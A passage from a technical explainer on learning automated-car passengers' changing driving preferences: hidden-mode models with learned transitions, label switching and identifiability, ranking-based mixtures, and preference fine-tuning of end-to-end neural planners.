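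The motivating example for the mode utility is a calm driver who is cut off by another car. The driver thinks that a more aggressive style would have left no room for the other car, and so becomes aggressive. The formula is simpler. It scores only the trajectory that happened, not what would have happened under another style, so γ can express a tendency such as becoming competitive after slow, cramped driving.

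Adding the same vector to every mode's γ changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels in the softmax. With two modes, only the difference between their parameters matters, so Basu and colleagues learned only that difference, α. Their simulator had five features, so they had to learn five reward weights for each mode and five entries of α, or 15 numbers in total. The reward weights can't be reduced this way, because adding the same vector to both modes' weights would change what the passenger chooses in each mode.

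The mode utility also depends on where each feature's zero lies, because it uses the features of a single clip. A comparison uses only the differences between two clips, so it doesn't matter whether the software measures speed from zero or from the speed limit. If a clip's features are all zero, every mode gets the same score. A passenger who is competitive most of the time, whatever happens on the road, may therefore be hard to represent unless the designer adds a constant feature.

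### Which changes of mode are possible?

Some changes of mood are more natural than others, so the designer also supplies a matrix G. Its entry Gᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from mode i to mode j when the last trajectory favours no mode over another. Combining it with the mode utility gives

P(i → j | ξ) = Gᵢⱼ sⱼ(ξ) / Σₘ Gᵢₘ sₘ(ξ).

If G is uniform, every entry is 1/k, where k is the number of modes. G then cancels from the formula, so the last trajectory alone determines the chances. Basu and colleagues recommend a uniform G for modes with no natural order.

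If G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the passenger never changes mode. The parameters γ then have no effect, so we could not learn them from any number of answers.

A band matrix allows changes only between neighbouring modes. For example, if the modes are defensive, neutral and offensive, a passenger might be equally likely to stay in the current mode or move to any neighbouring one.

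| From | To defensive | To neutral | To offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Offensive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose another car cuts in, and the softmax of the mode utilities is 0.1 for defensive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for offensive. A neutral passenger becomes offensive with probability 0.7. A defensive passenger can't become offensive directly, so the formula divides the probability between the other two modes, giving 0.33 for staying defensive and 0.67 for becoming neutral. This passenger would need a second event to become offensive. Because the model allows one change of mode per clip, the length of the clips limits how quickly the mode can change.

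The software also needs the probability that the passenger starts in each mode. Basu and colleagues use the stationary distribution of G, which is the long-run share of time the passenger would spend in each mode if nothing on the road favoured any of them. The shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 for the band matrix above. Every distribution is stationary for the identity matrix, so the designer has to pick one, and Basu and colleagues suggest treating the modes as equally likely.

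### A question with a history

An ordinary comparison shows two short clips with nothing before them, so the software has no record of what led to the passenger's current mood. Basu and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical query, which is a chain of linked comparisons. The passenger first watches a context clip, then chooses between two ways of continuing from its end. The next comparison shows two ways of continuing from the end of the clip they chose.

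The context clip is meant to reset the passenger's mood at the start of each chain. This assumes that the next mode depends only on the current experience, but someone who has just watched twenty irritating clips may still be irritated after the context clip.

The first answer is evidence about the reward weights, and it also determines what the passenger experiences next, which influences their mode in the second comparison. Because the second pair depends on the first answer, the designer has to prepare two alternative second pairs. A chain therefore needs seven clips, of which the passenger watches five. A third comparison would raise the total to 15. Basu and colleagues used two comparisons per chain, each with two options, though Bıyık later wrote the model to allow more options per question.

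### Adding up over the hidden modes

If the software knew the passenger's mode during each comparison, it could use the ordinary softmax with that mode's weights. Since it doesn't, it considers every possible sequence of modes, multiplies the probability of the sequence by the probability of the answers under it, and adds up the results:

P(a₁, a₂ | w, γ) = Σ P(i) · P(i → j | ξ₀) · P(a₁ | wⱼ) · P(j → l | ξ₁) · P(a₂ | wₗ).

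The mode is i during the context clip ξ₀, j during the first comparison and l during the second. The two answers are a₁ and a₂, and ξ₁ is the clip the passenger chose in the first comparison. The sum runs over every combination of i, j and l, so it has eight terms with two modes and 27 with three. Bayes' rule then updates the belief about w and γ together.

For example, a passenger might have two modes, with a uniform G and β = 1. In cooperative mode they weight speed at 0.2 and gap at 0.8, like our defensive passenger, and in competitive mode they weight speed at 0.8 and gap at 0.2, like the hurried one. The software measures both features relative to ordinary traffic, so negative values mean slower or tighter than usual. The competitive mode's mode-transition parameters are lower than the cooperative mode's by 0.4 for speed and 0.9 for gap, so slow, cramped driving tends to make this passenger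 competitive.

| Clip | Speed, gap | Difference in mode utility | Chance of competitive mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: a car cuts in and dawdles | −0.7, −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| A: drop back for the next car | −1.3, 1.7 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| B: speed up and block it | 1.3, −1.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

A is slower than B by 2.6 and leaves 3.4 more gap. In cooperative mode, the passenger gains 2.2 in reward from A and chooses it with probability 0.9. In competitive mode they lose 1.4 from it, and the probability is 0.2. The software doesn't know the mode, so after the cut-in it predicts A with probability

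0.27 × 0.9 + 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.39.

Suppose the passenger chooses A anyway, and the second comparison offers another choice with the same differences. Having just watched the calmer clip, they are now in cooperative mode with probability 0.73, and the chance of choosing A rises to

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71.

If they had chosen B first, the chance of choosing A next would have stayed at 0.39. The model's prediction for the same question therefore depends on the earlier answer. The probabilities of the four possible pairs of answers are 0.28 for A twice, 0.11 for A then B, 0.24 for B then A, and 0.37 for B twice.

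The passenger's first answer is also evidence about which mode they were in when they gave it. The probability that they were in cooperative mode was 0.27 before the answer, and by Bayes' rule it rises to 0.62 once they choose A.

### Why the previous mode drops out

The calculation of 0.71 did not use that 0.62. Under a uniform G, the chance of entering a mode is the same from every previous mode, so the long sum splits into two separate factors:

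P(a₁, a₂ | w, γ) = [Σⱼ sⱼ(ξ₀) P(a₁ | wⱼ)] × [Σₗ sₗ(ξ₁) P(a₂ | wₗ)].

Basu and colleagues implemented this version with two modes. Basu's dissertation notes that the formula doesn't depend on the initial mode. The equations imply the stronger result that the mode during the first comparison doesn't affect the second answer either, though neither work mentions this. The implemented model depends on the last trajectory but not on the previous mode.

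The model therefore can't represent a mood that lasts from one comparison to the next. If G instead gave a 0.8 chance of staying in the same mode and a 0.2 chance of switching, a passenger who chose clip A while cooperative would choose it again with probability 0.84, and one who chose it while competitive would do so with probability 0.48. The implemented version predicts 0.71 for both.

The restriction arises because Basu and colleagues simplify the transition formula. To remove its denominator, they require all permitted changes from a given mode to be equally likely in G. With two modes, a designer can allow or forbid a change, but can't specify that staying is more likely than leaving. The denominator is only a sum over the modes, so keeping it would have added very little computation.

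The split also means that a chain is equivalent to two separate questions. The software would get the same second factor by showing ξ₁ as the context clip of a new question with only one comparison. Chaining saves the passenger from watching another context clip, but it has no statistical advantage within this model. Real passengers may react more strongly to the consequences of their own choice than to a clip they didn't choose. That would be a good reason to keep the chain, but the model doesn't include this effect.

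*Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) has the opposite limitation. It models how drivers follow the car ahead, and notes that a driver can act differently at the same gap and speeds. It attributes this to a hidden regime, such as cruising, closing in or defensive braking, each with its own parameters. In the basic version, a matrix sets the chance of entering each regime from the previous one, regardless of what has just happened on the road. Basu's general formula allows for the influence of both the previous regime and events on the road.

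Even the general formula is poorly suited to frustration that builds up. A passenger may tolerate two cut-ins and lose patience at the third, but a model with two modes records only the current mode, not how many cut-ins led to it. A band matrix with calm, irritated and angry modes could capture a little more of this buildup.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) tested this kind of build-up in a small simulated grid. An agent heads for a goal, and each barrier it meets adds one to a hidden frustration counter. Its chance of giving up and turning back is 0.15 times the count, up to a limit of 0.9, and the count returns to zero after a switch. From 1,024 recorded trajectories, they learned one reward for pursuing the goal and another for giving up. They estimated which reward was active at each step with a recurrent neural network, which keeps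 a running summary of everything so far. Their method predicted unseen trajectories better than the alternatives. A method based on a memoryless chain predicted them almost as well, but the reward it learned for giving up was less accurate.

A simpler way to include history is to treat each recent sequence of situations as a separate situation, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. In a maze with 127 places, two steps of history give 16,129 combinations. On recordings of mice in such a maze, the recurrent network predicted behaviour better than a method that included history this way. The three intentions the network found corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring.

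Like Basu's implemented version, the model of Sheng and colleagues treats the modes at different steps as independent once the software has computed their probabilities, so this independence is not a problem in itself. But their probabilities depend on the whole history, while Basu's depend only on the last clip. A car could keep Basu's simple formula and add features such as the number of cut-ins so far to the mode utility. But Sheng and colleagues learned from demonstrations by simulated agents, mice and people operating robot arms, and passengers answering questions would supply far less data.

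### Which mode is which?

The labels "mode 1" and "mode 2" are arbitrary. Swapping them in both w and γ doesn't change the probability of any answer, so every explanation of the answers has an equally good version with the labels swapped. This is called label switching. With three modes, there are six equivalent versions.

The problem becomes serious when the software averages its samples. Suppose half the samples have the cooperative weights under the first label and half have them under the second. Both modes then average 0.5 on speed and 0.5 on gap, and α averages zero. The learned model therefore describes a passenger whose preferences never change.

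Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) point out in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that putting the modes in a fixed order avoids this. Basu and colleagues fix the order by requiring the first entry of γ to be larger for mode 1 than for mode 2. If the first feature in the example is speed, the cooperative mode has the larger entry, so it is always mode 1. The software excludes the mirror image because it breaks this rule.

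The rule works less well when the first feature has little effect on the passenger's mode. The two versions then lie very close to the boundary, on opposite sides, so an uncertain belief will include samples that resemble each version. Basu acknowledges that the rule did not fully prevent label switching in the simulations, and gives this as the reason the software learned α slowly. Ordering the modes by a feature that separates them more clearly would help, but the designer may not know in advance which feature that is.

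Zhao and colleagues distinguish label switching from a deeper problem, that truly different parameters may predict the same answers. No ordering can solve this. The passenger in the example chooses A with probability 0.39 after a cut-in and 0.71 after a calm clip. A second passenger might have milder modes, choosing A with probability 0.39 when competitive and 0.71 when cooperative. If this passenger always turned competitive after a cut-in and cooperative after a calm clip, both passengers' answers would follow the same pattern. To tell them apart, the car would have to show other events or offer other choices.

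### Sampling a belief with several peaks

Adding up over hidden modes also means that the belief may no longer have a single peak.

Suppose the passenger picks B after a cut-in and, in another chain, A after a calm clip. The probability of both answers is 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.43 under the true parameters and also under their mirror image. Halfway between the two, each mode has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the chance of choosing A is always 0.60. The probability of the two answers falls to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 there, so the likelihood has a valley between two equally good explanations.

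Basu and colleagues sample the belief with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a version of the random walk described earlier. It works for a belief of any shape if the walk is long enough. The prior is uniform over the permitted values and zero elsewhere, so the walk rejects any step that breaks the ordering rule. Bıyık also limits each mode's reward weights and transition parameters to vectors of length one or less.

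The ordering rule removes the mirror images, but other peaks may remain, and a walk can stay on one of them for its whole run. Checking that several walks agree is therefore more important here than with a single set of weights.

### Choosing a whole chain

The software chooses the context clip and both comparisons together, using volume removal. A chain of two comparisons has four possible pairs of answers. To score a chain, the software averages each pair's probability over the belief, squares the four averages and subtracts their sum from one. Basu and colleagues drew their chains from a database of 10,000 random ones.

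The software could choose a better second comparison if it waited for the answer to the first. But it would then have to sample from its updated belief and search again while the passenger waited, and the mood produced by the last clip might fade during that time.

Volume removal has the same flaw for chains as for single questions, since a chain of identical clips gets the highest possible score, 0.75. Bıyık suggests using information gain instead.

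The software learns about changes of mode mainly by comparing answers to similar questions after different events. If every context clip showed the same cut-in, and the car asked only the first question in the example, the passenger would choose A 39% of the time, which a single set of weights could explain. The software therefore has to vary the context clips as well as the choices that follow them.

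Even then, the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose half of the passenger's comparisons follow a cut-in and half follow a calm clip, and the software only has to distinguish a passenger with two modes from a steady one who chooses A 55% of the time after either kind of clip. On average, it would take about 56 answers to favour the passenger with two modes by 20 to 1. The real software has to consider far more than two explanations, because all 15 numbers are unknown.

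## Can separate preference modes be recovered from people's answers?

Basu and colleagues first tested their model of changing preferences on simulated passengers whose true modes they had chosen. They separately scored the reward weights of each of the two modes and the transition parameters α by averaging the dot product between samples from the belief and the true values. A low score can mean that the belief has settled on the wrong values or is still spread out.

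### Simulated passengers

The easiest test involved no driving, and its features were random numbers that could occur in any combination, unlike those of real clips. The passengers always entered the more probable mode and always chose the clip with the higher reward in that mode. Averaged over five sets of true values, the estimates converged well within 600 questions.

Such passengers are much easier to learn from than real ones. The passenger in the earlier example chooses to drop back for the next car 39% of the time after a cut-in and 71% of the time after a calm clip. If they never made mistakes, these figures would be 0% and 100%.

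The researchers then used driving clips, again with error-free passengers and five sets of true values. The software picked its questions from the 10,000 stored chains, either by volume removal or at random. These are the average scores after 600 questions.

| What the software learned | Volume removal | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights, mode 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward weights, mode 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
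| Mode transitions (α) | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Choosing the questions clearly helped with only one of the modes. The scores for α show that the method learned something, but not everything. A random guess that followed the rule for ordering the modes would score about 0.14 on average, while a score of 0.60 is still 53 degrees from the true direction.

When passengers made errors, the software still learned all three sets of numbers, but this test ran for 2,000 questions, and α again converged slowly. The software learned a mode's weights sooner when the passenger spent more time in that mode, as one would expect, since only answers given in a mode are evidence about its weights. A rare mode would therefore take especially long to learn, even if it is the one in which the passenger most dislikes the car's usual driving.

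No passenger would answer this many questions. Each question is a chain that involves watching five clips and giving two answers, so 600 questions mean 3,000 clips and 1,200 answers. At five seconds a clip, watching them would take over four hours, and 2,000 questions would take about 14 hours.

### Ten people, two similar sets of weights

For the user study, the researchers first learned a general set of reward dynamics from 50 hierarchical queries and used the resulting belief as the starting point for each of the ten participants. This belief already favoured legal driving, so fewer questions were needed to establish that preference.

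To test what the software had learned, the researchers showed each participant a context clip followed by five possible continuations. Two were the best trajectories under the learned weights, one for each mode. Two more came from copies of those weights with random errors about half the size of the weights, and the last came from a copy with errors about twice the size of the weights. Participants rated how much they would like to ride in each car.

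Participants rated the trajectories from the learned weights higher than those from distorted versions of the weights, and the difference was statistically significant. But the study didn't include a car with a single set of weights learned from the same answers, so it can't show that two modes describe people better than one.

The two modes were also very similar. Participants sometimes rated one mode's trajectory highly and sometimes the other's, but their preference did not depend significantly on which mode they were in. The average reward under the two sets of weights differed by only 6 to 12%, depending on the participant.

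This percentage is a poor measure of how different the modes are. In the lane-change example, the three manoeuvres' rewards average 0.62 for both the defensive and the hurried passenger, a difference of 0%, yet each passenger's favourite manoeuvre is the other's least favourite. The weights themselves are better evidence, and Basu and colleagues did not find significantly different weights for the two modes in any individual participant.

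### Were there two modes to find?

Basu and colleagues suggest that only a small region of the possible weights produces legal driving. Most weights would send the car off the road or into other vehicles, so most questions go towards ruling these out, and few are left to distinguish a calm style from an impatient one. They also suspect that their simulator wasn't realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. Basu concludes that the study missed the emotions that change people's preferences, and calls for more realistic simulators.

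A simpler explanation is that these ten people did not have two modes, at least not for choices like these. Further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. If the software used its questions to learn to drive legally, more questions would separate the modes. If the simulator was too dull, more questions wouldn't help but a more realistic simulator would. If people's preferences are steady, neither would make a difference.

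The method could also have hidden real modes. The participants' two sets of weights looked close to each other, but any remaining label switching would have pulled them together. The shared starting belief could also have done this if it contained two similar modes.

Researchers could run a more direct test, without a model of modes, by showing people the same pair of clips after a cut-in and after a calm drive and counting how often they choose to drop back. For the passenger in the example, about 36 answers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the change from 39% to 71% at the 5% significance level. If the cut-in made no difference, there would be little reason to learn what triggers a mode.

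### Two opposite moods can look like guessing

Even unlimited answers may not reveal the modes. Suppose a passenger spends half the time in a mood with weights w and the other half in the opposite mood, with weights −w. If one clip's advantage under w is d, the chance of choosing it is

½ × 1/(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ × 1/(1 + exp(d)) = ½,

whatever the value of d. Every comparison comes out at 50%, whether the passenger's feelings are mild or violent, and the answers look just like those of someone who picks at random.

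Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameters always predict different answers, apart from swapping the modes' labels. This passenger's modes are not identifiable from separate comparisons, because each answer could come from either mood and nothing shows which answers came from the same one.

A ranking links a passenger's comparisons between clips, provided the passenger stays in one mood while making it. Suppose clips A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 in one mood and −2, 0 and 2 in the other. In either mood, the passenger puts B in the middle in 77% of rankings, compared with 33% for someone who ranks at random.

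Asking the same question twice in the same mood can also help. A passenger who chooses A 90% of the time in one mood and 10% in the other will repeat their answer 82% of the time in either mood, compared with 50% for someone who can't decide and picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this problem in pairwise preference data, where answers may disagree because people have lasting differences in preference or because they were forced to choose when they had no preference. It considers repeating questions and letting people abstain.

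### Which theorem says what?

Basu and colleagues state that only one set of weights can be learned from pairwise comparisons, citing *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018). Basu's dissertation makes the same claim but cites Zhao and colleagues. The two cited theorems concern different kinds of answers, and a later theorem in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) weakens the claim considerably. All three theorems assume that people choose by the softmax. The table shows their results for two modes.

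| Source | What the person does | Can the answers separate two modes? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ranks three items | Not always |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ranks four or more items | Yes |
| Chierichetti and colleagues | Chooses from pairs; modes equally common | Not always |
| Chierichetti and colleagues | Chooses from pairs and triples; modes equally common | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chooses from pairs of at least five items | Almost always |
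| Zhang and colleagues | Chooses the best of three, from at least four items | Almost always |

Zhao and colleagues' theorem is about full rankings of a fixed set of items. For a set of two, it implies only that comparing the same pair over and over can't separate two modes. The result by Chierichetti and colleagues is closer to the car's problem, but it shows only that comparisons can fail to separate modes.

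"Almost always" means that a passenger with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being an exception. Counting the unknowns suggests why Zhang and colleagues need five items. With four items, each of the two modes has three free scores, because only the differences between scores matter, and the share of time in each mode adds one more unknown. That makes seven unknowns but only six pairs to compare, whereas five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

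The theorem assumes unlimited answers, though, and a passenger close to an exception would have to give a great many. Someone who spent 52% of the time in one of two opposite moods would choose a given clip at most 52% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from a coin toss would take nearly 5,000 answers.

Getting the modes wrong doesn't always matter. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a car manufacturer learning what its customers want. Two different sets of parameters predict exactly the same choices, so the manufacturer can use either to predict what new customers will prefer, but neither reliably explains why. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar worry about a 2008 analysis that sorted Irish voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique answer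 with that many blocs, so quite different blocs might fit the votes equally well.

An automated car needs more than correct predictions of choices between clips. For the passenger with two opposite moods, predicting a 50% chance of each choice would be correct for every pair of clips, but it would not help the car decide how to drive.

### Does modelling the transitions solve the problem?

Basu argues that modelling what triggers each mode makes the modes identifiable. It probably helps, because if a cut-in puts the passenger with opposite moods into one mood 80% of the time, their answers after cut-ins are no longer split evenly. But neither the conference paper nor the dissertation proves that the modes are then identifiable, and Basu acknowledges that there is no guarantee for more than two modes.

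Whether the modes can be recovered also depends on how different the compared clips are. The earlier passenger with milder modes, who always turns cooperative after a calm clip, answers the example's question just as the original passenger does. If the two clips were four times as different, the milder passenger would choose to drop back after a calm clip 97% of the time, but the original passenger would do so only 73% of the time, which is how often they are in cooperative mode. Choices between very different clips show how often each mode occurs, and choices between more similar ones show how strong the preferences are within it. In traffic, however, the need for safe trajectories limits how different the clips can be.

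### Ranking six trajectories

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, drop the model of transitions and ask for rankings. They assume that each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, which may belong to different people or to one person at different times. Their example of the latter is a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. If pₘ is the share of rankings that come from mode m, then

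P(ranking) = Σₘ pₘ P(ranking | wₘ).

The person picks the best trajectory according to softmax probabilities, then the best of those left, and so on, using the same weights each time. The software learns each mode's weights and share together, and uses information gain to choose which trajectories to show.

Myers and colleagues use another theorem by Zhao and colleagues to decide how many trajectories to show. It guarantees that rankings of K items almost always identify M modes if K is at least six and M is at most ((K − 2)/2)!, where the fraction is rounded down before taking the factorial. Six trajectories are therefore enough for two modes, and eight for up to six modes. A stricter result by Zhao and colleagues shows that even four are enough for two modes. Picking the best of three would be easier still for a passenger, and Zhang and colleagues show that this almost always works too,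 given unlimited answers. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the theory to other kinds of incomplete ranking.

Myers and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lunar lander and a robot arm that puts a banana on one of three shelves. They first simulated 100 pairs of people with different weights, and each pair ranked 15 randomly chosen sets of six options. The error fell steadily when the software fitted two sets of weights. When it fitted only one, the typical error hardly changed, and the average error grew because the two people in some pairs wanted very different things.

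For the lander, choosing the rankings by information gain cut the number needed by about 35% compared with random choice and by about 60% compared with volume removal. Volume removal did worse than random choice. Basu and colleagues' 2019 software used volume removal, which may partly explain why choosing questions helped them so little.

In the lander study with real people, 24 participants saw an instruction before each ranking, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The software had no record of which instruction they had seen. In the robot study, 26 people worked in pairs, and the software had no record of which partner gave each ranking. Using information gain to choose the ranking questions sped up learning significantly in both studies (p < .05). With the lander, the software learned as much from nine or ten of these questions as from 15 random ones.

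These results show that software can learn from a mixture of preferences created by researchers, but not that a single passenger has several modes, because the researchers either told participants what to want or mixed the answers of two people. The method also relies on each ranking coming from one mode. A passenger has to watch six clips before finishing a ranking, and an irritating clip could change the mood that the ranking is supposed to reveal.

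The designer must also choose the number of modes. In a simulation with five true modes, Myers and colleagues' software predicted about as well when it assumed seven, and did significantly worse only when it assumed one. (Five modes are more than the theorem guarantees can be recovered from rankings of six.) The designer can instead learn the number from the data, as *Modeling Preferences* (2023) does for groups of reviewers who both rank and rate what they review.

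### Hidden moods or visible causes

A mixture such as that of Myers and colleagues records how often each mode occurs but not what brings it on. Basu's model adds the triggers. A third option needs no hidden modes and simply lets the weights depend on what the car can observe. If c is 1 after a cut-in and 0 otherwise, the weights can be w + cv, where v is the change that a cut-in causes. The reward is then

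w·Φ(ξ) + v·(cΦ(ξ)),

which is an ordinary weighted sum with twice as many features. The belief keeps its single peak, there are no labels to swap, and comparisons are enough to learn the weights as long as the clips vary in the right ways.

The table shows what each model would eventually predict for the passenger in the example if half of the questions followed a cut-in and half followed a calm clip. The last column assumes five features.

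| Model | Chance of dropping back after a cut-in | After a calm clip | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5 |
| Mixture of two modes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Two modes with learned transitions | 0.39 | 0.71 | 15 |
| Weights that depend on a cut-in | 0.39 | 0.71 | 10 |

For this passenger, weights that depend on the cut-in predict the choices as well as Basu's model and are much easier to learn. But they describe someone who mildly prefers to block the next car after every cut-in, while the passenger strongly prefers it after most cut-ins and strongly opposes it after the rest. Hidden modes can represent both preferences. The number of values to learn also grows quickly with the number of possible triggers. If all five features of the last clip could affect all five weights, there would be 30 values to learn, twice as many as in Basu's model.

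Hidden modes would be most useful if moods lasted, because a car that detected signs of impatience could then drive accordingly for the next few minutes. But the version Basu and colleagues implemented can't represent a lasting mood. It would therefore be sensible to start with weights that depend on visible events, and to add hidden modes only if people's answers still varied from one occasion to another in ways those events couldn't explain.

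### Rewards that switch during a demonstration

Demonstrations have an advantage here because a person usually pursues the same goal for many steps in a row, so the steps are linked, like the choices in a ranking. In 2026, Sheng and colleagues used these links to separate several rewards, which they call intentions, within a single recording.

The method alternates between two calculations. The first uses Bayes' rule to update a neural network's probability for each intention at each step, given the observed action. The second refits each reward, weighting each step by these updated probabilities, and retrains the network to predict the probabilities.

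Recordings of ten mice in a maze supplied 238 sequences of 500 steps, or 119,000 actions, which are much richer data than a passenger's answers. The model assigned the mice's actions in new recordings a typical probability of 42% with one intention and 52% with three.

Separating the rewards does not make each one more accurate. In the small grid where an agent gives up after too many barriers, Sheng and colleagues' method recovered the value of giving up more accurately than a method with a single reward (average error of 5.60 against 6.74), but it was slightly less accurate on the value of pursuing the goal (2.40 against 2.06). The single reward mostly described the goal that the agent pursued first.

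Better prediction also does not reliably show how many intentions people have. When people operated a robot arm, four intentions matched recognisable phases of the work, such as grasping and carrying. Predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the most the researchers tried, but with five or more the phases became too short to interpret. Choosing the number of modes for a car by prediction alone might likewise split one mood into several meaningless ones.

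Some preferences may change gradually instead of switching. Sheng and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Ashwood and colleagues in which the reward changes smoothly over time, but they object that animals seem to switch between distinct strategies. Passengers could plausibly do both, losing patience suddenly after a cut-in and getting used to the car's driving over several weeks.

Sheng and colleagues' method needs the whole recording before it can assign intentions, so it could show that a driver had lost patience only afterwards, too late for the car to respond. In preliminary tests, a version suited to live use predicted behaviour about as well, but the rewards it learned were harder to interpret.

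## How is preference learned when a neural network plans the drive?

The planners described so far look for the trajectory with the highest weighted sum of named features. Many newer systems instead use an end-to-end planner, a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. The network contains millions of learned numbers, but none of them is a weight on gap or speed that a passenger's answer could simply raise or lower.

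Engineers have therefore found other ways to build in a preference. They can give the network an extra input, either a driving style or a vector of numbers that describes a particular person. They can also fine-tune the network, training it further so that it produces preferred trajectories more often and rejected ones less often. All of these methods need examples, and in much of the recent work the examples come from formulas or recorded driving rather than from passengers' own judgements.

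### A slider for aggressiveness

*STAGE*, by Liu and colleagues, adds one input to the planner, a style value from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive) that the user sets with a slider. The system learns what these values mean from comparisons between examples of driving. A network assigns a value to each example, and a softmax converts the values of the two examples being compared into a probability for each possible answer.

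The comparison is about which example is more aggressive, not which one somebody would like. To save labour, the researchers also use a formula to make the comparison. Its score rises with speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as that vehicle gets closer and as the car strays from its lane.

Aggressiveness is again a weighted sum of features, with weights that the designers fixed for everybody. The user can choose how aggressive the car should be but can't change how aggressiveness is defined. Someone who likes to drive fast with a large gap may find no good setting, because a higher value means both more speed and a smaller gap.

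The formula's answers are also free of errors, so they determine the order of the examples but not how far apart they are. Moving the slider from 0 to 0.5 could change the driving much more than moving it from 0.5 to 1.

The training data came from people who deliberately drove in varied styles in a simulator. During training, an encoder compresses a person's driving into the style value and a few other numbers, which cover everything unrelated to style, such as steering around a roundabout. The planner learns to reproduce the person's driving from the situation and all of these numbers. When the system drives by itself, it takes the style value from the slider and sets the other numbers to zero.

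In 20 random simulated scenarios, *STAGE* safely completed 92% of the distance on average. A similar network without the style value completed 83%, and plain imitation 51%. Results varied so much between scenarios that the difference between 92% and 83% could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same setting can seem more aggressive in one place than in another, so users may have to keep adjusting it.

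### A vector for each driver

*Drive My Way* starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. They then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator.

One encoder turns each questionnaire into a vector, and another does the same for short stretches of driving. Training makes the two vectors similar if they come from the same person and different if they don't. For a stretch driven by person m, it maximises

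P(m | driving) = exp(s_m / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ),

where sⱼ is the similarity between the driving and person j's questionnaire, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The options in this softmax are people, so the software is learning to guess who was driving, not what they enjoy.

The researchers then fine-tune the planner with the questionnaire vector as an input. In each situation the planner samples four actions, and training favours those closer than average to what the person did. So that the planner uses the vector, the researchers also pair each person's scenes with the questionnaire of the least similar driver, and rescale the recorded action to suit that driver. The printed formula for this rescaling seems to be inverted. If the first person's actions are on average twice as large as the second's, the formula doubles them when it should halve them.

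After training, the vector comes from the questionnaire alone, so the car can adapt to a new customer before it has any data on their driving. But two people who give the same answers will be driven the same way.

The researchers fine-tuned the planner on 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. They sorted all the drivers into clusters by their recorded driving, and checked whether the car's imitation of a person fell into that person's cluster. In the main comparison, which used 12 routes per driver, it did so on 11 routes for each of two familiar drivers and 10 for each of two new ones. An earlier method, which summarises each driver as a preference for speed or comfort, matched the right cluster on three to seven routes. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the car's driving resembled each person's, with averages from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. Both tests measure how closely the car matches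 a person's own driving, but many people want to be driven differently from how they drive.

Passengers can also give an instruction such as "I'm late for work". To teach the planner how to respond, the researchers use a reward with explicit weights:

R = w_safety R_safety + w_efficiency R_efficiency + w_comfort R_comfort.

GPT-5, a language model, takes the instruction and a description of the scene and suggests these weights. It also suggests a preferred speed, limits on how sharply the car may move, and a minimum time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed. Experts review the suggestions. Because the weights don't come from the passenger, someone who is late for work gets a driving style based on GPT-5's suggestions and the experts' judgment of what such a passenger would want.

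The car averaged 7.7 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 6.2 under conservative ones, compared with 7.7 and 7.2 for the original model. But it succeeded less often under aggressive instructions, at 67.4% compared with 71.6% under conservative ones. A version with fixed weights succeeded about 71% of the time under both, even though it still relaxed the time-to-collision limit for aggressive instructions. The drop therefore seems to come from changing the weights, which is a good reason to keep safety out of the trade-offs that passengers can change.

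### Preferred and rejected trajectories

Fine-tuning on preferences requires alternatives to compare. A driving log contains only one trajectory per scene (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*), so software has to generate the others and something has to score them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, use a planner that adapts 256 typical trajectories to each scene and picks the best. For each one, the network predicts how closely it resembles the human driver's trajectory. It also predicts five scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic: avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The reward is

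R = 0.1 log S_human + 0.5 log S_collision + 0.5 log S_road + log[(5 S_progress + 5 S_time + 2 S_comfort) / 12].

In an ordinary weighted sum, enough speed can make up for a collision. The logarithms prevent this because no score can exceed 1, so no term can be positive. A trajectory with a collision score of 0.01 therefore has a reward of −2.3 at best.

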